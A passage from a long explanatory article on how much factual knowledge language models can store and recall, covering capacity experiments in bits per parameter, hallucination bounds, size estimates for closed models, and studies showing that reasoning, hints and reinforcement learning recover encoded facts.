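They call the flat bottom of the curve the *floor*, the steep middle the *ramp* and the flat top the *ceiling*. On the floor, models mostly fill in a template. For example, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine political science references, and eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different dates.

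The larger models tested recalled papers that were more obscure. The papers that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

At the steepest part of the curve, a tenfold increase in publications adds about as many points as doubling the number of parameters. But a topic with more publications has more papers to remember, and each one may not appear any more often in the training text, so this comparison does not show that frequency matters less than size. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say only controlled training experiments could show whether frequency causes better recall.

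DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on a rarer topic, preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues use the formula to estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek has, to score 0.90 on the rarer topic. The published formula gives about 33 trillion with its rounded numbers, or 76 trillion if the calculation starts from DeepSeek's actual score.

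There is little evidence even for that range. DeepSeek's score on the rare topic comes from a single list of up to ten references, and the catalogue has only 32 works on the topic for it to name. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's quality scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency, so the gap between these two topics is not typical of the model. Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for very rare topics.

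## How many facts a network can hold

GPT-3 might have missed rare facts because its weights had no room for them. Experiments with invented facts show roughly how many facts a network can hold.

Researchers express a network's storage capacity in *bits per parameter*, the amount of information it stores divided by its number of weights. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one city from a list of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

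### Invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models only on biographies of invented people. (Yuanzhi Li is not the Li who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.) A program picked each name from 160 million possibilities, then chose a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun at random. These choices add up to 47.6 bits per person. The program wrote the biographies from sentence templates, varying the wording and order each time.

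Because the facts are random, a model can do better than chance only by storing them. A model that has learned the list of 200 birth cities but not who was born where gives each city a probability of 1/200. Its penalty for the right city is 7.6 bits, measured with base-2 logarithms. If training raises the probability of the right city to 50%, the penalty falls to 1 bit, so the weights have stored 6.6 bits about that fact. For a set of N people, the total is

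bits stored = N log₂(N₀/e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀/e^p₂)

Here N₀ is the number of possible names, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The terms p₁ and p₂ are the model's average penalties, in natural logarithms, for a name and for a person's attributes. With perfect recall, p₂ is zero, and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits for their attributes plus a few bits for the name. The capacity ratio is the total number of bits divided by the number of parameters.

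Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million invented people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models recalled nearly everything when the facts amounted to at most 1.8 bits per parameter. The facts about a million people come to about 55 million bits, so they would fit in a model with about 30 million parameters.

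The amount of knowledge stored per parameter hardly depended on the depth or width of the network. Even removing all the feed-forward layers made little difference, so the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, can store facts too. Rounding each trained weight from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Repetition mattered much more. With 100 appearances per fact instead of 1,000, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

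### Random sequences and company records

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, using random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 per sequence. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total amount each model memorised stopped rising. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision went unused.

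Repetition may explain part of the difference from Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. About 36,000 sequences are enough to fill the 6.9-million-parameter model in this study, and training on a dataset of that size would show the model each sequence about 57,000 times. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that training beyond 1,000 exposures would raise capacity much, and the two kinds of data differ in other ways.

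Unlike random sequences, ordinary text has patterns that a model can learn, so a model that completes "2^100 =" correctly may have memorised the digits or calculated them. Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation by comparing the model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits about that passage beyond what general patterns of language would predict.

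When the researchers trained small models on web text, memorisation measured this way rose with the amount of text until the models reached capacity, then fell as they began to learn patterns that apply to many passages. The 3.6-bit figure therefore measures total capacity, which has to hold specific facts along with everything else a model learns.

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used real facts from a commercial table of 10 million companies, such as a firm's founding date or legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could reproduce at least 95% exactly, rather than calculating capacity in bits from prediction errors.

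Capacity grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports the same proportional growth for small transformers, the type of network behind all these models, when capacity is measured at 99% accuracy.

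Capacity also rose with the number of passes through the data, levelling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts to the required accuracy.

Lu and colleagues repeated the size experiment on Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts. Extrapolating from a linear trend, they estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all of it. At that rate, about 67 parameters per fact, a model of GPT-3's size could hold about 2.6 billion facts. The estimate assumes that the trend stays linear up to models thousands of times larger than those tested.

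Models also waste some of this capacity. When Lu and colleagues trained a model to name a company's representative and also to name the company from the representative, the two tasks took as much capacity as two unrelated facts. Facts that the model could have worked out, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes, also took as much capacity as unrelated ones. Only closely linked facts about the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, took less.

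### The sum for GPT-3

At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion weights could hold 350 billion bits, or about 44 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, they could hold about 79 gigabytes. RAG's index covers 21 million passages of 100 words each, or roughly 13 gigabytes of plain text at six bytes per word.

The table repeats the calculation under less favourable conditions. The last row uses an experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much unrelated text.

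| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Room in GPT-3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences, repeated until the model is full | 3.6 | 79 GB |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 44 GB |
| Biographies, 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 22 GB |
| Biographies, 100 exposures, 7/8 of the text unrelated | about 0.05 | about 1 GB |

In the first three rows, GPT-3 has more than enough room for the passages. Plain text also takes up far more space than the facts in it, because much of its wording is predictable. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but GPT-3 could hold ten times that amount at 2 bits per parameter.

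Raw capacity therefore does not explain why GPT-3 failed on 70% of Natural Questions. Its scores at different sizes support this. At 2 bits per parameter, the 13-billion-parameter model has room for only 3.3 gigabytes, about a quarter of the passages, while the full GPT-3 could store all of them three times over. The score rose from 21.0 to 29.9 between these two models, slightly less per doubling in size than the average over all sizes. It should have risen sharply if lack of space for this text had been the main obstacle.

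This calculation extrapolates from capacity experiments on models with at most about 500 million parameters to GPT-3, which is 350 times larger. The ratio was steady over the range tested, but nobody has filled a model of GPT-3's size with invented facts to see if the ratio still holds.

### Too few repetitions

Most facts appeared far less often in GPT-3's training than in the training of the models in these experiments. Brown and colleagues report that training covered the 3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia 3.4 times, but less than half of the filtered web pages.

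One pass through a text can expose a model to the same fact many times. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times. But the questions in Natural Questions are often about details that few articles mention. At 3.4 passes, Wikipedia would have to state a fact about 29 times for the model to see it 100 times, and about 290 times for the model to see it 1,000 times. A fact that appears in one article and nowhere else gets three or four exposures, about a tenth of what Lu and colleagues' models needed before they could memorise anything reliably.

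These thresholds are probably too strict for GPT-3. The largest BLOOM model, which is about the same size, correctly answered a quarter of TriviaQA questions that had only about ten relevant documents in its training text. Some of those answers may have been good guesses, but small models would have answered fewer correctly. Li also cites research in which models with 7 billion parameters learned facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. Lu and colleagues' 95% criterion is also demanding, since a model that recalls half of a set of facts counts as not having memorised the set.

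Even so, how rarely some facts appear in GPT-3's training data explains its errors better than a lack of room to store them. This explanation also fits the results for T5, which answered more questions correctly after extra training on the names and dates in Wikipedia, with no increase in its size.

### Competition from other text

Wikipedia supplied only 3% of the tokens that GPT-3 trained on, and the rest of the text took up capacity in the same weights. A capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter comes to about 2 bits for each of the 300 billion training tokens. That would be enough to memorise the whole text only if general patterns made the average token as easy to predict as a choice among four equally likely options. The average token is harder to predict than that, so GPT-3 has to lose some of the detail.

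Allen-Zhu and Li tested competition between facts directly by drawing seven-eighths of the training tokens from a pool of biographies of 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared in training. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for those facts fell by a factor of about 20. With 300 exposures it fell by a factor of 3, and with 1,000 by a factor of 1.3.

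The variety of the other text caused the harm, rather than its amount. When the competing biographies repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as before. GPT-3's web text included both repeated and varied material, with well-known facts on millions of pages and many details that appeared only once. It also repeated many facts from Wikipedia, which would have helped the model learn them. The 1 gigabyte in the last row of the table is therefore a pessimistic figure, but it shows that competing text could reduce the model's capacity from more than enough to too little.

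Labeling every useful biography with a special token at the start reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The training included no explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, which would be easy to do.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) goes further and argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the raw parameter count, partly because structured knowledge takes up space. If a hundredth of GPT-3's 44 gigabytes were available for random facts, they would have less than half a gigabyte. However, the paper makes this argument to justify an assumption in its theory and does not measure the available memory in a model like GPT-3.

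Competition among facts may make recall decline gradually rather than suddenly. Smith and colleagues based their S-shaped curve on the idea that many facts share the same weights, so the other facts act as noise when the model recalls any one of them. Under this assumption, a larger model has less interference, and a more frequent fact has a stronger signal. A rare fact can become unreliable long before the network reaches the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured.

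### Stored bits and correct answers

A model can store most of the information in a fact and still give the wrong answer. If training raises the probability of the correct birth city from 0.5% to 30%, the weights have stored 5.9 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify it. But if another city has a probability of 40%, the model will name that city and score zero on exact match.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found this gap when they trained models to reproduce long texts and phone books. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In some runs the average penalty fell almost to zero, yet the model reproduced hardly any of the text correctly. It got a few difficult tokens wrong, and each error caused errors in the tokens after it.

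A program that always picks the most probable token will pick the right one whenever its probability is above 50%. GPT-3 used beam search, so that threshold does not apply exactly. But as with Xu and colleagues' models, the number of bits GPT-3 stores cannot be converted directly into a number of correct answers. A model can also complete a familiar sentence with a fact but fail to produce the same fact in reply to a question.

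### A limit from counting

The experiments measure how much networks do store. A counting argument proves that there must be some limit. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, consider a model with P parameters of b bits each. Its weights can be set in at most 2^(bP) different ways. If the model is to be able to learn any possible set of facts, it needs at least one setting for each set, which requires

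P ≥ (number of names / b) × Σ log₂(number of possible values)

In the researchers' test data, each person has one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. The bits needed for these attributes add up to 31.2 per person, so at 2 usable bits per parameter, a model needs at least 15.6 parameters for each person.

The proof assumes perfect recall and treats every combination of values as possible. Real facts are less random, since a person's country, for example, gives some information about their age. Such links reduce the number of parameters needed, but Houliston and colleagues say the requirement still grows in proportion to the number of effectively independent facts. The proof also doesn't account for training, so a real network may fall well short of the limit. When Houliston and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each additional fact took about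 8 parameters, or roughly 1 bit per parameter.

Their second theorem concerns a model that can query a database. They describe a transformer with at most eight blocks that reads the question, copies the name into a query and copies the result into its answer. It has to recognise each type of question, so its size depends on the number of attributes. Its size doesn't depend on the number of names or values, and the same weights would still work if more people were added to the database.

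This works because the facts are stored in an external database, which still grows with every fact. The theorem assumes that the database returns the right value whenever the query has the correct form, and that questions follow fixed templates. It proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. In the researchers' experiments, models given fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised the database instead of learning to use it, and did badly on new facts. With more facts, they learned to write general queries, and the number of parameters they needed stopped growing.

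RAG does not meet these assumptions because it finds passages by similarity rather than by an exact key. Even with the right year's index, it answered about 30% of the questions about political leaders incorrectly. The theorem explains why looking facts up scales better than memorising them, but it does not guarantee that a particular retrieval system will beat a particular closed-book model.

### Errors that more parameters cannot remove

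Even a model with unlimited capacity would lack facts missing from its training text. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, such a model must also generate false statements at a predictable rate.

The conditions include *calibration*, which means that the model's probabilities match how often things occur. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in real text.

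Some facts cannot be worked out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch, where and when. If half of the lunch reports in the training text describe a lunch that appears only once, the Good-Turing estimate, a classic statistical result, implies that about half of all future reports will describe lunches that are not in the training text. A calibrated model therefore has to give about half its probability to lunches it has not seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and vastly more are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to lunches that never happened.

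The facts seen once are thus a way of estimating how many facts are missing. The theorem does not say that the model will get the once-seen facts themselves wrong. In its simplest form, it gives this bound with at least 99% probability:

false statements ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the formula does not include the number of parameters. With a million documents, a once-seen share of 20%, perfect calibration and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, at least 19.3% of the model's statements of this type would be false.

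Kalai and Vempala assume that the world does not change and that training documents are independent, contain no errors, and include at most one such fact each. They also assume that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Without the equal-frequency assumption, the error term grows with n. *Innovation* (2026), which restates and extends these results, notes that the bound then becomes vacuous once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

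The result bears only indirectly on GPT-3's scores. It covers text generated without a prompt, whereas a question narrows down what the model should say. It also concerns false statements, which a model could avoid by declining to answer, but declining would not earn a point under exact match. Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination is not inevitable, because further training can reduce it, though this worsens calibration. They see no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times in the training data, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

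### Guessing a model's size from what it can recall

If rare facts take up a roughly fixed amount of space, how well a model recalls them should give some indication of its size. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026, is based on this idea. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, and outsiders usually estimate them from prices and response speeds.

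Li chose facts that are hard to compress. Someone who knows roughly when universities were founded can narrow a founding year to about 500 possibilities, but picking the right one still takes about 9 bits. The hardest questions came from Wikidata and databases of computer scientists. A model had to name a researcher's field along with a paper, system, institution or co-author, so that a lucky guess at the field would not be enough.

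Li estimated the sizes of closed models from the line relating accuracy to size in public models. In the first version, the estimates were about 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and about 5.3 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Two researchers who signed as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis with Li's code and found two main problems. The first was in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so small models, which often guessed, could score below zero on the harder levels. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zeros.

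Replacing negative scores with zeros made small models look better and the fitted line too shallow. On the original line, a score 0.1 higher corresponded to 4.8 times as many parameters, compared with 2.3 times as many after the negative scores were restored. The difference matters most for the leading closed models, whose scores lie near or beyond the top of the range Li used to fit the line.

The second problem was the questions themselves, 131 of which Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous or wrong, out of 1,400. These included a quarter of the questions about researchers, many of whom share a name with another computer scientist. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

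After correcting both problems, they estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, less than a sixth of the original figure. They do not claim this is the true size. They consider the basic idea sound, but think an estimate that changes this much with the scoring is unreliable.

A later version of Li's paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 ambiguous questions and gives ranges instead of single figures. When Li left out each model of known size in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% range still runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. The new range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion, and Benjamin and Lawrence's figure is at the bottom of it.

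The method also assumes that closed models store facts as efficiently as the public models used to fit the line. A model trained on more text about obscure subjects would appear larger than it is, and one that often refuses to answer would appear smaller.

Two other findings are less sensitive to these choices. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their weights for each token. In both versions of Li's analysis, a model's total number of weights predicted its recall better than the number it used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar result with invented biographies, where a model that used 8.8% of its weights per token lost only about a quarter of its capacity.

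Benjamin and Lawrence also confirmed Li's finding that newer public models recall rare facts no better than older ones of the same size. The finding held in every variation of the analysis they tried.

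## Facts that are stored but not recalled

GPT-3's score on Natural Questions about doubled when its prompt included 64 examples, although its weights stayed the same. The examples may have made stored facts easier to recall, or they may only have shown GPT-3 how to word an answer so that it counted as an exact match.

The same number of examples raised the score of InstructGPT, GPT-3's descendant, by 21 points under exact-match grading, but by only 4 when Kamalloo and colleagues graded the answers by hand. By that measure, about four-fifths of the apparent improvement came from how the answers were worded. The share could be different for GPT-3, but its doubled score is weak evidence of a recall problem. Experiments that first check whether a model holds a fact and then ask about it provide stronger evidence.

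### Reciting a passage and answering questions about it

*Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers trained BART on Wikipedia passages and then blanked out the parts that answered certain questions. BART got credit for filling a blank only if it also reproduced the words that followed. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions about most of the passages and tested it on questions about the rest.

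After training on 160 passages, BART could fill in 72.6% of the blanks, but it answered only 6 of the 93 test questions correctly, compared with 4 for a version that had never trained on the passages.

Fine-tuning on questions damaged BART's memory of the passages, and afterwards it could fill in only 10.9% of the blanks. When the researchers marked passages and questions with different tokens, BART could still fill in 51.4% after fine-tuning, but it answered only 10 of the 93 questions. The damage therefore explains only part of the gap between filling in blanks and answering questions.

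Training BART to write out the relevant passage before answering helped more, raising the number of correct answers from 6 to 19. For example, BART had trained on a sentence saying that Southern California is often abbreviated "SoCal". It answered "Southern California" when asked directly for the abbreviation, but "SoCal" when it wrote out the sentence first.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, got larger models to do this using only examples in the prompt. Their example is the tenth decimal of π. A textbook is unlikely to state that this digit is 5, but it may well print the first ten decimals, so a student who has memorised them can write them out and read off the answer. On Natural Questions, recitation raised the exact-match score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM from 29.0 to 31.3, and that of OpenAI's Codex from 31.5 to 35.8. The higher scores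 come from a majority vote over 20 recitations and the lower ones from direct answers, so some of the gain may come from the voting.

### Ten questions about each fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) applies a similar distinction, between encoding a fact and recalling it, to much stronger models. To build its question set, WikiProfile, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and write ten questions about each fact. They kept the 2,150 facts whose questions all had a single clear answer.

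One of the paper's example facts is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. Two of the ten questions about it test encoding. In one, the model gets the Wikipedia text up to the club's name and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same text and then a question about the club. Four more questions test recall without the text. Two are versions of "Where did Oasis play their first show?", and two are versions of the reverse question, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

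Each of the 13 models answered every question eight times. A question's grade, g, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of clearly correct or incorrect ones. The rules are:

encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests

known: g > 0.5 on all four recall questions

The researchers deliberately set a looser standard for encoding than for recall. One successful completion was enough evidence that the weights held a fact, but recall required the model to answer correctly however the question was asked. They ran the recall questions with and without *reasoning*, text that a model writes before giving its answer. They ran the encoding tests only without it, so that models could not work out the answer step by step.

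These rules sort facts into five profiles. If a model can complete the passage about Oasis and answers all four recall questions without reasoning, the profile is *direct recall*. If it can complete the passage and name the club but can name the band only after reasoning, the profile is *recall with reasoning*. If it still cannot name the band after reasoning, the profile is *recall failure*. If a model cannot complete the passage but can work out the answers from other things it knows about Manchester's music clubs, the profile is *inference without encoding*. If it cannot work them out, the profile is *encoding failure*.

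The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of Google models with public weights.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
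| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 0.9 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and with reasoning they still failed to recall 11% to 12%.

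Between the smallest and largest Gemma models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The researchers conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can access. But recall also improved considerably. The smallest model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, the next two 24% and 37%, and the largest 47%. Recall failures still became more common because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall.

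### Rare facts and reversed questions

The researchers also compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. So this model's difficulty with rare facts is mostly in recalling them. In small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, popularity affected encoding much more. The lower accuracy on rare facts that Kandpal and colleagues found in older models could therefore come from a failure to encode the facts or a failure to recall them.

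Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A, which is called the *reversal curse*. GPT-5 could answer both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine.

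This result is good evidence that the weights hold the fact in some form. The researchers take it as evidence that models have learned the link in both directions and only fail to recall it in one, but multiple choice doesn't quite show that. When "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check it using the forward link from the band to the club, without any link from the club to the band.

### How much of the gap comes from the rules?

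A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. This difference alone would create a gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%. The true effect should be smaller, because a model that passes one test about a fact is more likely to pass the next.

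Under the full rule, GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of the facts it had encoded. It would have failed on 17% if it had needed to answer only the two direct questions, so requiring answers in both directions roughly doubles the failures. In an ordinary test like Natural Questions, a model has to recall a fact only once, in one direction. The lower figure is therefore more relevant to GPT-3's scores, though some test questions will be reversed.

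The encoding figures may also be too high. The model is given at least 30 words of the original passage, and a strong model might infer the answer from them without having stored it. The researchers tried to choose answers that were hard to guess. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of facts, so not every model can infer the answers from the passages, but stronger models guess better. Testing the same models on passages about events after their training ended would show how often they can guess correctly.

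The third problem is that all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers of language models tend to include in their training text. The 95% to 98% figure probably doesn't apply to facts that appear only in a local newspaper or a specialist database, a limit the researchers acknowledge. However, the main pattern doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold. Even when a model had to be right more than 99% of the time, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts and failed to recall many of them.

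### Giving the model the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested recall on the same three question sets used to test GPT-3. They gave each model the first token of the correct answer and let it write the rest, much as the first sound of a name can help a person who almost remembers it. They left out one-token answers, because the hint would have been the whole answer.

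The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In 13 of the 16 models, which ranged from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, it corrected 40% to 50%. A random first token lowered accuracy.

A hint can also help a model guess an answer it never stored. If the question is who painted *Nude Descending a Staircase* and the hint is "Marcel", the model might guess "Marcel Duchamp" because he is a famous artist called Marcel. In English, longer first tokens helped more, as this explanation predicts, but even a single letter helped.

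To separate recognition from guessing, the researchers compared the correct first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and had been given the same probability by the model. The models continued the correct token more confidently. When they could reason first, they also correctly answered most of the questions that the hint had helped them get right. But they could seldom find the right start by themselves. Having them try different first letters hardly improved accuracy, because they still ranked their own wrong answers higher.

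### Why reasoning helps with a one-step question

Reasoning helps a model recall facts, such as where Oasis first played, but why it does so is less obvious than why it helps with a long calculation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall* with three models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off, so the weights are the same in both conditions. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a difficult set in which about 90% of the questions need only one step, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

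They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For a question with 2 correct answers out of 100, pass@1 is 2% and pass@50 is about 75%. A higher pass@1 could mean only that a model gives a familiar answer more consistently. A higher pass@100 means that it produces correct answers that otherwise did not appear in 100 attempts.

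Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, often by more at large values of k. It nearly doubled some of the pass@k scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into steps is probably not the main reason for the gains.

Reasoning gives a model more computation before it answers. A network puts each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute for an immediate answer. Each reasoning token adds another pass through those layers, and later tokens can use the results. The researchers tested the effect of this extra computation by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, the filler raised accuracy on a single attempt from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and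 from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the length itself mattered, although on SimpleQA Verified adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens was counterproductive.

The model scored about 28% and 57% with its own reasoning. Filler text therefore produced most of the improvement on a single attempt, but the content of the reasoning mattered more over many attempts.

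The researchers call the benefit of that content *factual priming*, meaning that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. They extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that only repeated the question or gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of the same length and recovered most of the gain in pass@k.

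In one example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could after listing the first nine. It may have learned the kings as a list without learning their numbers, much as someone can recite the decimals of π without knowing offhand which is the tenth. Answering would then take some counting as well as recall.

Priming can also mislead, because the model may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference, but a smaller difference remained among answers to the same question.

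The results in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also suggest that reasoning mainly helps recall. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason, produced a correct answer at least once for more questions but became less consistent, so training may be necessary for the full benefit. Even with such training, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that four reasoning models do not do their best reasoning by default on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

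### Training a model to recall

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, improved recall without any reasoning by using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries each question several times, and training makes its correct answers more probable and its wrong ones less probable. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions, so the model could not learn the test answers during training. An AI judge marked the answers, so unusual wording mattered much less than it does under exact match.

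| Model | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 30.2 | 46.4 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 22.8 | 36.9 | 54.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 21.4 | 34.1 | 49.4 | 59.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the training questions changed the Natural Questions scores by less than 3 points, so the models were probably not just learning what kind of answer the test expects.

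Before reinforcement learning, the models often needed 16 or 32 attempts to match what they later achieved in one or two. With 256 attempts, the original models could usually reach the same answers, so the training seems to have made existing knowledge easier to produce. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since 256 attempts are enough to try every plausible year for many events. But if the models had only been guessing, training on unrelated facts should not have made them more likely to give the right year.

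### Were GPT-3's errors due to lack of room?

OpenAI suggested that Natural Questions might be testing the limits of GPT-3's capacity. The recall experiments further weaken that explanation. They suggest that GPT-3 stored more of the answers than its score shows, and a stored fact uses capacity even if the model cannot recall it.

Nobody has published tests of which facts GPT-3 encoded, so the number it stored but could not recall is unknown. In WikiProfile, 58% of the facts that the largest Gemma model could not produce even with reasoning were recall failures, compared with 34% for the 4-billion-parameter version. GPT-3 is larger than either model but much older, so neither figure is a safe estimate for it. GPT-3 also had to answer immediately after "A:", without first reasoning or reciting a passage.

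The reinforcement learning results also cast doubt on extrapolations from GPT-3's scores to models with trillions of parameters. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 34.1 on Natural Questions, close to the 34.6 that the 72-billion-parameter version scored before it. The smaller model already stored enough of the answers to do that well, so an estimate based only on the original scores would have overstated the number of parameters needed by a factor of about ten.

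Reinforcement learning did not improve scores on SimpleQA, a set of much harder questions, where the three models in the table had started at 4% to 5%. They rarely produced a correct answer to these questions during training, so there was little to reinforce. Models this small may not store such obscure facts in their weights.

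## The same model with and without documents

Documents can help a model answer a question when it never stored the relevant fact or cannot recall it. OpenAI's original table does not show how much documents help, because GPT-3 and the original RAG system also differed in other ways. Later experiments tested the same model on the same questions with and without documents.

### Questions graded by popularity

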